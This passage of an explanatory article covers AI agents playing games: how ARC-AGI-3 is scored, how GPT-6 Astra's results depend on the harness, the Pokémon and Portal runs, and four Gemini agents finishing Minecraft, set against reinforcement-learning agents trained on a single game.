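S = min(1.15, h/a)²

The baseline is roughly the median number of actions taken by the people who completed the level. A model that takes twice as many actions as the baseline gets 25% for the level, and one that takes ten times as many gets 1%. Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the weights rise from 1/15 for the first to 5/15 for the last, so a model that matches the baseline on the first level and completes no others gets 6.7% for the game.

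When the benchmark came out in March 2026, Anthropic's Opus 4.6 had the best score, 0.50%. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview scored 0.40% and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 scored 0.20%. A model could get 0.50% by finishing only the first level of every five-level game, using three to four times as many actions as people need. These results were close to the near-certain failure that Togelius and his colleagues had described.

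Six months later, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with one harness and 99.9% with another on 55 of the private games, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

### What the two harnesses preserve

ARC Prize's standard harness works the same way for every developer's model. It gives the model the information needed to solve each game, but the model has to record anything it will need later in visible notes. The second harness, the Provider Adapter, uses memory features that OpenAI designed for its own models. It preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one move to the next and uses compaction, which replaces the older part of a long conversation with a summary.

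In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had criticized the benchmark's harness for discarding all hidden reasoning after each action, so the model had to work out the game again at every move. The harness also deleted the oldest messages once the conversation exceeded 175,000 characters. One screen has 4,096 cells, so the model could look back at 42 screens at most. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and turned on compaction, the score of an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, rose from 13.3% to 38.3% on the public games.

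The table shows Astra's scores on the private games and the cost of each run at four settings for how much the model reasons before answering.

| Reasoning effort | Score, standard harness | Score, Provider Adapter | Cost, standard harness | Cost, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,098 | $17,332 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,705 | $18,817 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,166 | $21,298 |
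| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,791 | $23,457 |

Astra did better with the adapter and no hidden reasoning than with the standard harness and maximum reasoning effort. With the standard harness, it did worse at low effort than with no hidden reasoning, perhaps because at low effort it put less of its thinking into the notes it could keep.

TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which came from the standard harness. The fair comparison is Astra's 62.7% with Sol's 7.8%, still a large improvement in about two months. But the headline overstates the harness's role. OpenAI's similar memory settings had raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score only to 38.3% on the easier public games, so the adapter cannot explain Astra's score without a better model.

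Which harness is fairer depends on the purpose of the test. The standard harness allows a like-for-like comparison between developers. But the adapter is arguably closer to the conditions people play under, since human players remember why they made their last move. With the adapter, Astra at maximum effort needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average.

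In a separate test, Astra could also run its own code, and it wrote new tools for each game. For a maze with guards, it started with a route-finding program, added the rules of combat, then modelled how the patrols move. Another program checked its predictions against the screen. In effect, Astra built the simulator that a planner needs, which gets around one of the sceptics' objections, at least for small games with fixed rules.

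The benchmark leaves out much of what makes commercial games difficult, since its games are turn-based, always respond to an action in the same way, and have a definite end. ARC Prize says it is not claiming that Astra has human-level general intelligence. The best run cost about $342 per game, while human testers received about $13 per attempt, before bonuses.

Private games prevent a model from memorising solutions, but a developer could still train it on thousands of similar games. The foundation believes this happened, intentionally or not, with its earlier puzzles. Google's Gemini 3, for example, used the puzzles' colour numbering even though the prompt did not mention it. Astra appeared six months after ARC-AGI-3, and it is impossible to tell from its score alone whether it was trained on similar games.

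### *Pokémon* and *Portal*

Language models have also finished several commercial games. In May 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro completed *Pokémon Blue* after several hundred hours, with a lot of help. According to The Decoder's *Google's reasoning LLM Gemini 2.5 Pro beats Pokémon Blue*, an independent developer gave the model data from the game's memory, a text map of the explored areas, and separate copies of Gemini that planned routes and solved boulder puzzles, and sometimes intervened directly. By July 2026, OpenAI had reported that GPT-5.6 Sol finished *Pokémon FireRed* from the screen image alone, so such help had become less necessary.

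In September 2026, an enthusiast known as CozyBlaze had GPT-6 Astra play *Portal*, a puzzle game in which the player creates linked openings in walls and floors. According to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra model autonomously completes Portal in 24 hours*, the game stayed paused while the model computed its next inputs. Astra received screenshots and its character's position and returned a series of inputs. The game then ran just long enough to carry them out.

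The run took about 24 hours and 3,336 tool calls, an average of 26 seconds per call. At OpenAI's list prices, it would have cost $571.18, or about 17 cents per call, but CozyBlaze's $200 subscription covered it. A video of the run with the pauses removed lasts about two hours, so the game was paused for more than 90% of the time.

CozyBlaze says that the run is not a benchmark. The pauses meant that the model didn't need to react quickly, and the position data let it rely less on images to find its way. *Portal* came out in 2007, and solutions to all its puzzles are easy to find online, so Astra may have known many of them. In comments on SIMA 2, Togelius called playing in real time from images alone "hard mode", according to NYU Tandon's *Google DeepMind is using Gemini to train agents inside Goat Simulator 3*. The *Portal* run was neither in real time nor based on images alone.

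*Slay the Spire 2* is a better example of a new game, since OpenAI says it came out after GPT-5.6 Sol's training data ended. The model beat a randomised challenge in the game. However, its training data may have covered the original card game, and one win is too few to estimate a success rate.

### Four agents in *Minecraft*

On 15 October 2026, Google DeepMind published a paper by Maxence Faldor, Satinder Singh and Roberta Raileanu about four agents that finished *Minecraft*, which usually means killing the Ender Dragon. All four used Gemini 4 Argon, Google's newest large model. The researchers started them in a randomly generated world, gave them the goal and did not intervene. They call this, to their knowledge, the first "end-to-end autonomous completion of Minecraft by AI agents", as quoted in Engadget's *Google Gemini 4 agents just beat Minecraft with no human intervention*.

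The agents wrote short JavaScript programs, such as one that walks to a certain place and mines all the iron nearby, and ran them through Mineflayer, a free library for controlling *Minecraft* characters. They did not see the screen or press keys. After each program ran, the agent read a text report of its position, health, finds and errors, then wrote the next program. A program ran for 33.5 seconds on average, according to Infobae's *Gemini de Google logra terminar Minecraft después de 27 horas* (2026). An agent that chose a button 15 times a second would make about 500 decisions in that time.

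The run lasted 27 hours and 14 minutes and used 2,783 programs. The agents divided the work through the game's chat and kept shared notes on errors and useful tricks. To locate the underground stronghold with the portal to the dragon, one agent threw two magical eyes from different places, recorded their flight every 50 milliseconds, and calculated where the two flight paths would cross.

The agents also died 605 times, or once every 2.7 minutes on average. Ordinary monsters caused 351 of the deaths and the dragon 69. The final fight took almost 14 hours because ten crystals on tall pillars kept healing the dragon. Around the 21st hour, one agent discovered that it could climb stacked dirt and break the crystals by hand. The team destroyed all ten within the next 4 hours and 40 minutes and killed the dragon 39 minutes later. The agents used this method repeatedly without any change to their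 weights.

Exame's *IA do Google morre 605 vezes antes de zerar Minecraft* (2026) notes that Gemini already knew *Minecraft* from its training data, so it did not have to discover that the dragon exists or which items lead to it. Mineflayer also supplies information that a human player cannot see, and a plug-in plans walking routes. The researchers chose the Easy setting. They report a single run, which is not enough to show how often the team would succeed.

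Earlier projects had killed the dragon with more help, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google DeepMind says four AI agents beat Minecraft in 27 hours*. One used a fixed world with the monsters' attacks switched off, and another gave Claude Opus 5 a set of 37 ready-made tools. Estimates of the Gemini run's cost range from $520 in Tom's Hardware to $1,620 in Engadget, at the standard price.

Dreamer, a reinforcement learning agent rewarded for intermediate steps, needed about nine days of continuous play to find its first diamond in the same game, according to Scientific American. Expert players need 20 to 30 minutes. Dreamer had to discover through play much of what Gemini could recall from text, so the difference between them reflects prior knowledge more than learning speed.

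### Agents trained on one game

The language models' success suggests that broad knowledge and a usable memory can make up for a lack of practice, at least when the game waits for each move. These results don't make agents trained on a single game any more general. A PPO agent trained on one Mario level, for example, has no knowledge from text and no way to receive instructions.

Developers also use reinforcement learning to train language models, typically on tasks where a program can check the answer, so the game results are not clear evidence in favor of methods without it. This training may have taught the models habits that help in new games, such as testing an idea before relying on it. But the game results do not show how much it contributed compared with training on text.

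Practice on one game can still beat general knowledge. *Measuring General Intelligence with Generated Games* (2025) tested language models on newly invented games against agents trained by reinforcement learning on those same games. When the models lost, the agent had usually beaten them outright; they rarely lost by making an invalid move. In one game, OpenAI's o1 traded pieces and left its own side undefended, which let the agent advance unopposed. Newer models might do better.

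Reinforcement learning can also start from scratch in an unfamiliar game. In a 2025 trial contest for ARC-AGI-3, the winning entry trained a small network to predict which actions would change the screen, then tried those actions in the hope of finding a solution by chance. It scored 12.58% on three hidden games. This score can't be compared with the 0.50% from March 2026, because that result comes from a different and larger set.

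A language model could also direct a trained agent, but only if the agent had learned to take targets as input. Given a request for coins, for example, the language model could select which ones Mario should collect.
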